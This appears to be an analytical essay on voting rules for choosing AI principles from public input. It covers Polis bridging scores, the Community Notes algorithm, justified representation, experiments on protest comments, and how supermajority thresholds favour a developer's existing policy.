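Suppose 1,000 participants form two opinion groups of 650 and 350, roughly the proportions in Anthropic's experiment. The smaller group includes 80 blind people. They vote like the rest of their group on most statements, so the software doesn't put them in a group of their own.

In the larger group, 96% agree with the statement "The AI should explain things with charts whenever it can." In the smaller group, all 80 blind participants disagree and the other 270 agree, so the group's agreement rate is 77%. The table shows how the score would change if the blind participants had their own group.

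| Division | Agreement in each group | GAC | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 96%, 77% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Blind participants counted separately | 96%, 100%, 0% | 0 | 0 |

With two groups, the statement would pass the 0.723 cut-off from Anthropic's experiment, even though every blind participant rejected it. The 77% rate doesn't show who objected, and it would be the same if 80 people with nothing else in common had mild doubts about charts. Adding a group usually lowers group-aware consensus (GAC) anyway, but here it falls to zero because of the blind participants' unanimous objection, which was hidden when they were counted in the larger group.

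A united minority can bring its group's agreement rate below half only if it makes up more than half of the group, which here would take more than 175 people. If the 80 blind participants were spread evenly across both groups, they could lower each group's agreement rate by at most eight percentage points.

Missing votes make such a minority even harder to find. If each person votes on about one statement in seven, only 11 or so of the 80 would vote on the statement about charts. When drawing the map, Polis would give the other 69 the average vote, which is strongly in favour.

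Polis's detailed report might reveal the objection. The software calculates how much more likely a group's members are than everyone else to vote a certain way, and here the smaller group is more than five times as likely to disagree. But when Polis selects statements to represent a group, it first looks for ones the group is unusually likely to agree with, and uses disagreements only if it finds none. Asking about disability in the sign-up form would be more reliable, provided the organiser thought to ask and then broke down the votes by the answers.

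### A scale inferred from ratings

Community Notes uses a continuous scale instead of groups. Contributors on X write notes under posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate those notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, named after the feature's earlier title. It models each rating as:

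predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The rater term allows for people who are generous or strict with every note. The software works out the positions, which are points on a scale, from the ratings alone, without asking anyone about their politics. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and raises the prediction. The note term is the appeal that the rest of the model doesn't explain.

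In this invented example, the overall mean is 0.3 and both raters have a rater term of zero:

| | Note term | Note's position | Prediction for a rater at +0.7 | Prediction for a rater at −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Bridging note | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The rater at +0.7 likes both notes equally. The partisan note appeals to this rater because of its position, so its note term is small, while the bridging note has a large note term because it also appeals to the rater at −0.7. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if its note term was at least 0.40. A note with a term of −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and anything in between needed more ratings.

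The software finds all these values together by minimising:

sum of squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (sum of squared terms) + 0.03 × (sum of squared positions)

The "terms" are the overall mean, the rater terms and the note terms. The penalty on them is five times the penalty on positions, so the model uses positions to explain ratings wherever it can. A note gets a high note term only if raters at different positions find it helpful.

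Twitter, as X was then called, had previously required 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful. In a survey experiment, notes selected by the new kind of algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes selected under the 84% rule. Wojcik and colleagues had used the same survey to choose the algorithm, so the 41% figure may be too high. In a later survey, the reduction was about 26%.

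Wojcik and colleagues also filtered the raters. They ran the model twice, and before the second run they dropped anyone whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time or who had written too many poorly rated notes. This removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. People who often disagreed with the eventual result could therefore lose their influence on it.

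### Later changes

X's documentation (2025) describes several models added to the original algorithm. A Core model scores notes that get most of their ratings from places where Community Notes is well established, and another model covers areas where it has recently launched. Separate models score notes on particular topics. Because a topic model uses only ratings on that topic, two people who are far apart on the general scale may be close together on the topic's scale. The Core model still filters raters, but the topic models don't, because filtering would leave them with too few ratings.

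Since February 2025, X has also had a rule that treats the two halves of the scale as groups. It marks a note as not helpful if all of these conditions hold:

- At least three raters on each side of zero have rated it.
- Its average helpfulness is 0.4 or less on each side.
- The mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less.

A note that scores 0.35 on one side and 0.20 on the other meets the last two conditions, but one that scores 0.40 and 0.25 doesn't. Two raters with nearly the same position can fall on opposite sides of zero, even if they are closer to each other than to most people on their own side.

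X also holds every qualifying note for at least 30 minutes, and some for up to 180, to collect more ratings before showing it. Since late 2025, AI accounts have been writing notes too. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found 27 of them enrolled, and human contributors rate their notes as they rate any others. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which requires agreement among people who have disagreed in past ratings.

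### Is one scale enough?

Wojcik and colleagues used a single scale because they had little data and adding a second scale improved the predictions only slightly. They expected to add more as the number of contributors grew, but X still uses one scale in each of its models.

Two people may support the same party but differ in how much they trust health agencies or newspapers. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, they agree despite that difference, but a model with only a left–right scale may put them at the same point and give the note no credit for their agreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether a single scale is enough by refitting the basic Community Notes model to X's public data from June 2026. After excluding notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, they had 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million people on 2.33 million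 notes.

They fitted versions with zero to three scales and checked how well each predicted a random 2% of the ratings that they had held back:

| Scales | Prediction error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | – |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

A second scale helped about a quarter as much as the first, and a third added almost nothing. These figures come from a smaller July release because X had by then replaced the June data. Andreou and Sirivianos had already compared zero, one and two scales on the June data, and two also did best there.

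They then shuffled the ratings at random, and the improvement disappeared, but the model still divided the spread of the notes evenly between two scales. PCA would also draw a map with two axes from random votes, so an axis on a Polis map doesn't prove that people disagree along it.

In another test, Andreou and Sirivianos checked whether the second scale reflects people's views or merely what a note is about. They worked out raters' positions from eight topics, then used those positions to predict ratings on two excluded topics, COVID and the war in Ukraine. The second scale improved the predictions more than the first did. A person's position on it must therefore reflect something that carries over from one subject to another.

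It is less clear what that something is. Andreou and Sirivianos read the main scale as left against right, because immigration, elections and climate divide raters strongly along it. They provisionally read the second as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine are furthest from its centre. But they didn't measure anyone's trust directly, so that scale might partly reflect region, language or how strictly people rate. The test with the missing topics also doesn't show that the scale that carries over is the one they call trust.

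People with at least 50 ratings form two camps on the left–right scale, but they are spread along the trust scale without a gap. A clustering method could therefore separate the political camps fairly naturally, while any border on the trust scale would be arbitrary.

### The notes that a single scale misjudges

Andreou and Sirivianos looked at the fifth of notes that divided raters least between left and right, keeping only those with at least 100 ratings. They then sorted these notes by distance from the centre of the trust scale. X had published 71.5% of the fifth nearest the centre and 11.7% of the fifth furthest from it.

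A model with one scale treats the notes furthest from the centre as only slightly partisan and not very helpful, even though people at one end of the trust scale do find them helpful. This doesn't mean that X should have published them, since some may be worse notes. These notes also have low note terms in the two-scale model, so adding a scale without changing the rule would still leave them unpublished.

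X would have to decide which disagreements a note needs to bridge. Requiring agreement across both scales would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would be more lenient. At present, left–right disagreement is the greater obstacle. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, X published 9.5% of those that united left and right but split raters on trust, and 0.45% of those that united raters on trust but split left and right. It published 18.3% of all notes with that many ratings.

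### How many notes ever appear

X had published 10.85% of the notes with at least five ratings in the June 2026 data, and probably a smaller share of all notes written. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* similarly reports that X never displayed the vast majority of almost two million notes, and that notes on divisive topics do badly.

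Andreou and Sirivianos give rates for ten topics. The right-hand column shows how far the average note is from the centre of the left–right scale.

| Topic | Published | Distance from political centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
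| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

Topics were assigned by searching for mostly English keywords, which matched only 21% of the notes, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern is clear. Left and right can agree that a fake giveaway is a scam much more easily than they can agree on what is misleading about an election. A low rate doesn't show that X is withholding good notes, since some notes are wrong or argue with an opinion. A subject with a low rate can also have many published notes. The data include so many notes about elections that X had still published about 9,400 of them, roughly ten times as many as on cryptocurrency. But a note is generally less likely to reach readers if its subject divides left and right.

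Among Community Notes authors who had also rated notes, 71.2% of notes fell on the author's own side of the left–right scale. The busiest 10% of raters contributed 61.5% of all ratings. X reported about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), but the numbers of ratings and active contributors had been roughly flat for two years.

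Organised raters may also be able to remove a note. Columbia Journalism Review describes a post about Jacqueline Kennedy whose note reached helpful status after about three hours. The account behind the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and the note lost its helpful status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the reporters found at least twenty similar requests from that channel and one other.

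### Why small language communities lose notes

X published 7.76% of the notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the main cause was a shortage of ratings, rather than a model built mostly on other languages placing Greek raters badly. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and notes with few ratings are rarely published in any language.

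To separate the two effects, they calculated what the Greek rate would be if Greek notes had the same distribution of ratings as notes overall. The Greek rate rose to 11.68%, statistically indistinguishable from the overall rate. The same adjustment raised the Korean rate from 14.19% to 22.83%. Of the ten language communities they studied, only Hindi remained below the overall rate, at 9.29%.

The adjustment has limits. Notes may get more ratings because X has published them, and the researchers identified languages only roughly, by script and accents. Greek notes with fewer than 100 ratings also appeared less often than other notes with similar numbers of ratings, and those with more appeared more often. Even so, Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that X should recruit more raters in small languages rather than lower the standard for them, because a small community's ratings would be the easiest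 for a coordinated group to take over.

### From notes to principles

The Community Notes calculation works on votes about any subject. The peacebuilding project used a version of it for statements about shared goals. But agreement across the scale means something different when people vote on a principle.

Contributors judge whether a note is accurate and helpful. Wojcik and colleagues could test the selected notes by checking whether readers became less likely to believe a misleading claim. There is no equivalent test for "The AI should protect free speech, even for offensive content." People may know all the relevant facts and still reject that statement, because they weigh free speech against harm differently. Agreement between opponents is some evidence that a note is sound, but agreement on a principle shows that both sides accept it, not that it is better than a principle they disagree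 about.

The filter on raters, which drops people who often disagree with the result, would also be much harder to defend in a vote on values. It may make sense if those people are careless about facts, but in a vote on values it would remove them for disagreeing.

Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones, because bad notes could harm Twitter's users and its reputation. An organiser choosing principles for an AI model can't assume that erring on the strict side is safer, since leaving out a widely held value also affects how the model behaves.

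The problem of hidden divisions does carry over. A statement such as "The AI should follow official health guidance" might get equal support from left and right but divide people by how much they trust institutions. If the organiser had asked participants only about their political leaning, the statement would look like common ground. Polis could detect the division if enough other statements were about trust, but not if this were the only one.

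Ratings can also be scarce when an organiser runs one conversation in several languages. People may skip statements they can't read, so statements in languages with fewer speakers will get fewer votes. Polis's small-sample correction would then lower the scores of the popular ones among them. Translating the statements or recruiting more speakers would address the cause, whereas lowering the cut-off for those languages would admit principles based on very few people's votes.

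## Does favouring agreement across groups exclude minority and contested values?

A bridging rule's effect on a value depends on who rejects that value and whether the organiser's software or sign-up form classifies those people as a group.

### Values that one group supports and another opposes

Group-aware consensus (GAC) and max-min agreement necessarily give contested values low scores. With two groups, a statement's GAC can't be higher than the lower of the two agreement rates. If 40% of one group agree that a chatbot should write satire about politicians, the statement's GAC is at most 0.40, even if everyone in the other group agrees. Its max-min agreement is also at most 0.40.

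Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B want the chatbot to write such satire, and everyone else wants it to refuse. The statements for and against writing it would both have a GAC of 0.09. Only a compromise that both groups accept could pass, such as writing satire with a clear label.

Some values divide people inside each group, as the two opposed seed statements did in Anthropic's experiment. If every group splits evenly on a statement, only 50% of people approve of it, so an ordinary 60% threshold would also drop it. Bridging changes the outcome for values that are popular overall but that a recognised group rejects.

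### What a minority can block

Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants form a separate opinion group, and the other 950 all support a statement. With the 0.723 cut-off from Anthropic's experiment, the statement fails if 14 of the 50 vote "disagree" or "pass". Under an 85% approval threshold, it would take 151 people to block it.

This gives 1.4% of the participants a lot of power, but only if the software puts those 50 people in a separate group, which it does not do for the 80 blind participants in the earlier example about charts.

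A veto is easy to defend when a principle would make the chatbot worse for the people who object, but harder to defend when the principle would help others without making the objectors worse off. The votes look the same in both cases, so no formula based only on votes can treat them differently.

### What a minority can get adopted

Blocking a principle doesn't get another one adopted. Suppose the 50 all want the chatbot to describe every image in words. The table shows how many of the other 950 would have to agree for this to become a principle.

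| Rule | Agreement needed among the other 950 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | just over 47% |
| GAC of 0.723, with the 50 in their own group | 72% |
| GAC of 0.723, with the 50 spread evenly over two groups | 84% |
| 85% approval | 84% |

Most people would probably accept a request like this, as they did the statement about accessibility in Anthropic's experiment. A minority value can therefore do well under a bridging rule if others endorse it. If others pass on it because the matter doesn't affect them, it fails just as it would if they opposed it.

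Being recognised as a group helps the 50 here, because it lowers the agreement they need from others from 84% to 72%. But this compares two ways of applying GAC. If an organiser switches from approval share to a bridging rule and keeps the same cut-off, no new statement can pass, leaving aside the correction for small samples. Approval share is the average of the groups' agreement rates, weighted by size, so it is at least as high as the lowest rate, while GAC and max-min agreement are never higher than the lowest rate. A bridging rule can bring in new statements only if the organiser also lowers the cut-off, or if the list has a fixed number of places and the rule frees some of them.

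### What majority support leaves out

Choosing items by majority support can shut out a large minority completely. In an example from Revel and colleagues, 100 people vote on 20 items to fill ten places. Sixty people approve one set of ten items, and the other 40 approve the other ten. Ranking by number of approvals fills all ten places with the majority's items, although a proportional list would include six of them and four of the minority's.

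GAC does not produce the proportional list either. Nobody in either camp approves the other's items, so all 20 items have a GAC of zero before the small-sample correction. With the correction, the majority's items score 0.023 and the minority's 0.016, so the majority's items again fill every place. If the organiser instead uses any reasonable cut-off score, the list is empty.

The next table compares a simple majority rule with a bridging rule that has a cut-off of at least 0.5, for a larger and a smaller group.

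| Value | Simple majority | Bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups support it | Kept | Usually kept |
| The larger group supports it, the smaller opposes it | Usually kept | Dropped |
| The smaller group supports it, the larger opposes it | Usually dropped | Dropped |
| The smaller group supports it, most of the larger group passes | Usually dropped | Dropped if passes count |

The main difference is in the second row. Bridging keeps out principles that the smaller group rejects, but it doesn't give their places to the smaller group's own contested demands.

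### The argument over consensus

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, make the general case for favouring agreement across divides. They worry that growing divisiveness may lead to political violence and make it harder for societies to tackle large problems together. They define bridging systems as those that increase mutual understanding and trust between people on different sides. Their examples are social media feeds, tools that collect responses from large groups, and discussions led by human facilitators, all of which they treat as ways of allocating attention.

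The argument about attention is clearest on social media, where the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* argues that engagement-based feeds push people towards polarisation. But most people who use a chatbot never read the principles in its constitution, so neither side will learn anything directly about the other if those principles are chosen because both sides like them.

A better reason to use bridging for a constitution is that people on both sides use the same chatbot. If group A's view of satire becomes a principle, the chatbot applies it to group B's members too whenever the subject comes up. The example with 60 and 40 people also shows that majority tyranny, which GAC's designers wanted to prevent, is a real danger. An organiser who leaves out both sides' demands at least avoids imposing one side's demand on the other.

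Critics can reply that leaving a question out of the constitution doesn't stop users from asking it. The model will still respond in some way, and one side may like that response much better than the other.

The political theorists Chantal Mouffe and Iris Marion Young both distrusted consensus. Mouffe holds that conflict over values is a permanent part of politics and that every consensus excludes someone. Young argued that when a discussion aims at a common good, privileged people's perspectives tend to define that good. Revel and Pénigaud cite Mouffe's work with Ernesto Laclau for the related point that no way of dividing the public into sides is neutral. *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) describes Ovadya's earlier proposal for social media as favouring content that reduces divisions an algorithm has inferred. An algorithm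 that misses a division can't favour content that bridges it.

An invented example shows what Young's objection would mean for a chatbot. Hiring software has rejected 150 of 1,000 participants, and these 150 form their own opinion group. In that group, 90% agree that "The AI should refuse to rank job applicants", compared with 40% of the other 850. In both groups, 95% agree that "The AI should be polite to job applicants." The politeness statement has a GAC of 0.90 and the ranking statement 0.36. The constitution would then require the chatbot to be polite to applicants but omit whether it should rank them, which would leave people who have never had trouble with such software no worse off.

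A simple majority would also have dropped the statement about ranking, because its approval share is 47.5%. Young's objection therefore applies to majority rule as well. Bridging adds the risk that readers will take the list as proof that the public agrees about AI in hiring, when people agree only about manners.

Seeking agreement across groups can also produce vague values. Moats and Ganguly discuss a project in which a chatbot tried to reach values that Republicans and Democrats share by repeatedly asking people why they held a view. They doubt that a value such as "The wisdom of elders is important" would guide a language model in everyday tasks.

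Supporters of bridging can answer that they don't want to suppress conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn want bridging systems to create space for "productive conflict", and *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* distinguishes constructive from destructive conflict. An organiser could use a bridging rule to select principles and publish the contested statements next to them. This would answer the complaint that consensus hides conflict, provided the organiser described the selected principles as what the groups could jointly accept, not as everything the public wants. It would not help people whose demands are still left out of training.

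### Justified representation as a yardstick

Justified representation (JR), a standard from research on electing committees, can test whether a rule leaves people out without relying on how the organiser divided them. If n people share the k places on a list equally, each place belongs to n/k people. The list satisfies JR if every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement includes at least one person who approves a statement on the list.

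With 1,000 people and ten places, any 100 people who approve the same statement have a claim to representation. They don't need to share a party, an age or a disability, and nobody has to identify them beforehand. Revel and colleagues consider this an advantage over fixed demographic categories, since people who agree about a city budget may disagree about a basketball game.

In the example with 60 and 40 people, a group needs only ten members to have a claim. The list that gives every place to the 60 fails JR because the other 40 approve ten items and get none of them. Swapping in one of their items would satisfy JR, although a proportional list would include four. JR is also easy to satisfy in the five-statement example, where any three-place list that includes S1 meets it, because only 100 people don't agree with S1 and a group needs 334 members to have a claim.

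A bridging rule can fail even this test. Revel and colleagues describe 12 people, in two groups of six, choosing three comments. Everyone in the first group approves comment 1, and everyone in the second approves comment 2. One person from each group also approves comments 3, 4 and 5. Comments 1 and 2 have a max-min agreement of zero because each has no support in one of the groups. The other three score one sixth, so the rule selects them, and ten of the 12 people get nothing they approve.

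Revel and colleagues illustrate the effect of favouring agreement across groups with the example of fans of two rival basketball teams. If a platform shows only posts that both sets of fans like, it may fill up with posts about a player who once played for both teams.

Requiring JR usually lowers the total score. Revel and colleagues measure this loss by dividing the best possible total score by the best total that satisfies JR. In the example with 12 people, a list that meets JR must include comments 1 and 2, so the total falls from one half to one sixth and the ratio is 3. For max-min agreement, the worst possible ratio equals the number of places.

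The loss in score is much smaller when people fall into a few groups and each group has a comment that all its members approve. The organiser can reserve one place for each group and fill the rest by score, so with k places and g groups the ratio is at most k/(k − g). With two groups, that is 1.33 for eight places and 1.03 for 75, the number of principles in Anthropic's public constitution. Revel and colleagues also prove a looser limit for groups whose members merely have similar preferences, which matters because real groups are rarely unanimous.

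### Ranking comments on campus protests

Revel and colleagues then tested JR on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble. The comments came from two Remesh sessions in the summer of 2024, each with about 300 Americans. There were ten questions, with between 105 and 310 participants each, and the team selected eight comments per question using three scores:

- Engagement was the number of people who approved a comment.
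- Diverse approval was max-min agreement across people who described themselves as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- The third score came from Perspective API, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw. It averaged their ratings for affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal story, reasoning and respect, without using any votes.

For each score, they compared the eight highest-ranked comments with a list that also had to satisfy JR. An algorithm started the second list with the comment that the most people approved. It then repeatedly added the comment with the most approvals among people who had approved nothing on the list so far, provided that at least n/k of these people approved it (39 people, with 307 participants and eight places). When no comment reached that threshold, the algorithm filled the remaining places by score.

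The table gives averages for the ten questions. A person is unrepresented if they approve none of the eight comments.

| Score | Unrepresented without JR | Unrepresented with JR | Lists that met JR without being required to | Best score ÷ score with JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 5% | 2% | 10 of 10 | 1.12 |

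The last ratio is the average of the results for the ten questions. Revel and colleagues' text gives 1.18, apparently by mistake.

Diverse approval left slightly fewer people unrepresented than engagement did. It did better on six questions, worse on three and the same on one. This is evidence against the idea that bridging shuts out more people than counting approvals does. But both rules left out many more people than necessary, and requiring justified representation (JR) lowered their scores by only about 5%.

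Revel and colleagues report that JR improved representation among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants alike. It did so on every question with engagement and diverse approval, and on 70% of questions with the classifier. Their overall figures are a little less uniform. On the question of what should guide administrators in handling protests, JR left the share unrepresented at 8% under engagement and 5% under diverse approval.

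The classifier's success was unexpected because it ignores votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that the qualities it favours may appeal to more kinds of people than a score designed to bridge three political groups. They also note that its success may be inflated, because it gives long comments higher scores and the model that Remesh uses to predict missing votes may overestimate how many people agree with them. Text classifiers can also exclude people. Revel and colleagues cite research in which civility classifiers disproportionately flagged comments in African-American English and comments about experiences of racism.

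JR did not fill the lists with minority opinions. The algorithm never needed more than two comments to satisfy JR, so the score alone determined at least six of the eight places. On the question of how to limit inappropriate protests, one of the two comments called for body searches, metal detectors and a strong police presence. The other read "Crowd control; dialogue." The algorithm chose both because many people approved them, not because they expressed an unusual view.

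A list can also satisfy JR while leaving many people out. When participants gave their impressions of how administrators had handled the protests, 23% (about 71 people) approved nothing on the diverse-approval list. The list still met JR because no 39 of these people approved the same comment. JR doesn't protect people whose views differ both from the majority's and from one another's.

### Comparing more rules on six of the same questions

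Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared a wider set of rules. Their six questions, with 105 to 307 participants each, came from the same Remesh data, so the two experiments aren't independent.

A question counted as controversial if five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20% of people with none they approved of, and as consensual if they left fewer than 5% without one. Two of the six questions were controversial, one about how people's experience of protests had influenced their views and the other about what makes a protest appropriate. The other four were consensual.

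The rules included engagement, bridging by max-min agreement across political groups, and random selection. A diversity rule chose opinions so that every opinion left off the list had a similar voting pattern to one on it. Three other rules were based on representation: JR, a balanced version in which each selected opinion stands for about the same number of people, and DiverseBJR, Hafid and colleagues' own rule, which is also designed to avoid near-duplicates. They also tried ChatGPT but left it out of the main comparison because it sometimes returned fewer opinions than requested.

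On the controversial questions, the results depended on what they measured:

| Measure | Best results | Bridging compared with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve nothing on the list | Representation rules on very short lists; diversity sometimes beat JR and its balanced version on longer ones | Better, but usually behind the representation rules |
| How well the list covers the range of opinions | Usually diversity, which aims for this | Generally better, especially on short lists |
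| Agreement across political groups on the best-supported opinion | Bridging, which aims for this | Better |
| Avoiding near-duplicates | Diversity, with DiverseBJR second on short lists | Both had more duplicates than the representation rules on short lists |

Selecting opinions by engagement left people with none they approved of as often as random selection did, and sometimes more often. If the most popular opinions all appeal to the same people, adding another represents hardly anyone new. Random selection can pick an opinion from outside that group.

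Bridging did much better on the four consensual questions, where most opinions had wide support. For lists of moderate length or longer, it covered the range of opinions better than the balanced JR rule and DiverseBJR. Hafid and colleagues' general ranking therefore depends mainly on two questions, one of which had only 105 participants.

The two experiments also produced different results on one of those questions. Hafid and colleagues write that bridging consistently improved representation compared with engagement. But when Revel and colleagues selected eight comments on what makes a protest appropriate, bridging left 28% of people unrepresented, compared with 25% under engagement. The number of political groups may explain the difference, since Revel and colleagues used three and Hafid and colleagues used five, from very liberal to very conservative.

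Hafid and colleagues also measured representation by political group, but they used the median group so that one badly served group would not dominate the result. This can hide what happens to a minority. If four of five groups are well represented and nobody in the fifth approves anything on the list, the median still looks good.

DiverseBJR improved results most on lists of two or three opinions. A constitution has dozens of principles, and almost everyone will approve of something on a list that long. Hafid and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to short summaries of public opinion than to the principles a developer uses in training.

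### Predicted votes

Remesh participants vote on only a few of the comments, so both experiments used a model to predict their votes on the rest. The researchers counted a participant as approving a comment if the model put the chance of agreement above one half. Revel and Pénigaud report that these predictions are right about 75–80% of the time.

Errors like these can make a list look more representative than it is. Suppose a person disagrees with all eight comments on a list and the model has a 20% chance of getting each of her votes wrong. If the errors are independent, there is an 83% chance that the model records at least one approval and counts her as represented. Actual errors probably aren't independent, and participants cast some of the votes themselves, but the true share of people who approve of nothing on a list could still be noticeably higher than reported.

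Hafid and colleagues also checked their results on real votes from 174 groups of five people in the UK's Habermas Machine study, all of whom had voted on the opinions in their group. The representation rules again beat engagement, except when only one opinion could be chosen. The check couldn't include bridging because the public data didn't record participants' political leanings. The comparisons between bridging and the other rules therefore rely entirely on the Remesh data and its predicted votes.

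### How systematic is the exclusion?

An exclusion is systematic if it follows from the rule itself, whatever the subject and whoever takes part. By that standard, bridging systematically excludes contested values when the opposing sides are recognised as groups and the list has a meaningful cut-off. This follows from the formulas alone. A list with a fixed number of places can still include a contested value if too few statements score higher to fill it.

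Favouring agreement across groups does not exclude all minority values. A small group's demand can pass if others accept it, and the group can block principles it rejects if the software identifies it as a group. Demands that others oppose or ignore predictably fail, but most would also fail under majority rule. The experiments on protest comments show no sign that bridging generally leaves more people with nothing than engagement does, although rules designed for representation usually do better than both.

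Those experiments counted people who approved nothing on a list, not the values that the list left out. Every statement that met the cut-off in Anthropic's experiment had at least about 82% support, so nearly all participants must have agreed with many of the resulting principles. The list would almost certainly satisfy JR, even though it doesn't answer several questions that divided the participants. A participant could approve 70 principles about honesty, respect and clear answers without finding the one she cares about most.

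The subject also affects how far the Remesh results apply to AI, because participants were answering open questions about protests, not voting on rules for a chatbot. Most statements in Anthropic's experiment had wide support, which makes them more like the consensual questions, on which bridging did well. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on votes about AI behaviour, or asked participants how much each excluded statement mattered to them, so there is no direct evidence of how often bridging drops a value that a minority considers essential.

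## What governs the model where no statement passes?

When a user raises a subject on which no statement passed, a chatbot's response depends on the rest of its training, any other instructions from the developer, and how it interprets the principles that did pass.

### Where the response comes from

Huang and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a subject the public constitution omits, the public model could still draw on the training it shared with the standard model, which Anthropic had chosen without the participants.

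Constitutional AI also trains the model on subjects that no principle covers, since the random draw can pair any request with any principle. For example, the public constitution has no principle on medical advice. If a training prompt asks whether a rash needs a doctor, the model may have to pick the friendlier answer in one comparison and the more factual one in the next. The model will learn a way of handling medical questions from these comparisons, even though nobody voted for it.

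Rejecting a statement doesn't add its opposite to the list. More participants disagreed than agreed that AI should have emotion, so that statement failed, but the public constitution has no general principle against showing emotion. Its closest principle favours the response with the least jealousy towards humans. Anthropic's own constitution includes an instruction to avoid implying that the model has "any desire or emotion". The public model therefore had less instruction against showing emotion than the standard model, even though the public had rejected the statement that AI should have emotion.

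### Two rules on political speech

Suppose 1,000 people vote on two opposed rules about election campaigns, and the organiser requires 75% support to adopt either one. Four hundred people agree only with the first rule, 400 only with the second, and 200 with both, because each sounds reasonable on its own.

| | Agree | Simple majority | 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should write campaign material for anyone who asks. | 60% | In | Out |
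| The AI should never write campaign material. | 60% | In | Out |
| Existing policy: the AI writes campaign material only for business customers. | No vote | – | Stays |

Under a simple majority, both rules pass, and the chatbot can't follow both. The 75% threshold avoids the contradiction but leaves the developer's existing policy in place. The organiser didn't ask about that policy. Perhaps only 15% would have agreed with it, but it would still have stayed, because only the alternatives had to reach 75%.

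Any 251 of the 1,000 participants can block a change by disagreeing or passing. They don't have to like the existing policy or even know what it is. A bridging rule with a strict cut-off protects the existing policy in the same way, and fewer people may be able to block a change if the software puts them in their own group.

### Why high thresholds favour the status quo

Rae asked in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969) how many members of a community must agree before it imposes a policy on everyone. One way to answer is to count the people who don't get what they want. If 700 of 1,000 people support a proposal, a 75% threshold rejects it and disappoints those 700, whereas adopting it would disappoint 300. Majority rule always disappoints the smaller number. Someone choosing a rule without knowing which side she would be on would therefore have reason to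 prefer majority rule, unless she thought it worse to have an unwanted policy imposed on her than to be denied one she wanted.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's book *The Calculus of Consent* gives a reason for requiring more people to agree. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they weigh two drawbacks of collective decisions. As more people have to agree, the group becomes less likely to choose something against a member's interest, but reaching agreement takes more time and effort. A rational person would choose the rule that minimizes the two drawbacks combined.

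Raising the threshold in a Polis conversation takes almost no extra effort, because participants vote once and don't negotiate. But a high threshold doesn't protect people from having a policy imposed on them, because if the public doesn't agree on a rule for a chatbot, the developer's rule still applies to everyone who uses it. Buchanan and Tullock instead compare collective action with leaving individuals to act privately.

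In *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules are a poor remedy for the faults of majority rule. One of her examples is a 2005 referendum in British Columbia on a voting system that a citizens' assembly had proposed. The proposal won a majority in 77 of 79 districts and 57.7% of the vote overall, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed in place with the support of a minority.

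Schwartzberg lists three common defences of supermajority rules, and each is weaker for public input into AI:

- **Stability.** A company that builds a service on a chatbot needs to know how the chatbot will behave. But a threshold for the public's statements doesn't stop the developer from changing its own policy, which it can do without any vote.
- **Consensus.** A legislative majority that falls short can bargain for more votes. Polis participants can only submit a compromise as a new statement and hope that enough people see it.
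- **Protection of minorities.** Schwartzberg replies that a veto is at least as likely to help the powerful as the vulnerable. With a chatbot, it always helps the developer if the developer prefers its existing policy.

In a later chapter, *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism*, Schwartzberg adds that the choice of threshold is arbitrary and that a high one can give the status quo "possibly fictive consensus support". In the campaign example, a developer could truthfully report "no consensus for change", but readers might wrongly infer that people were content with the existing policy.

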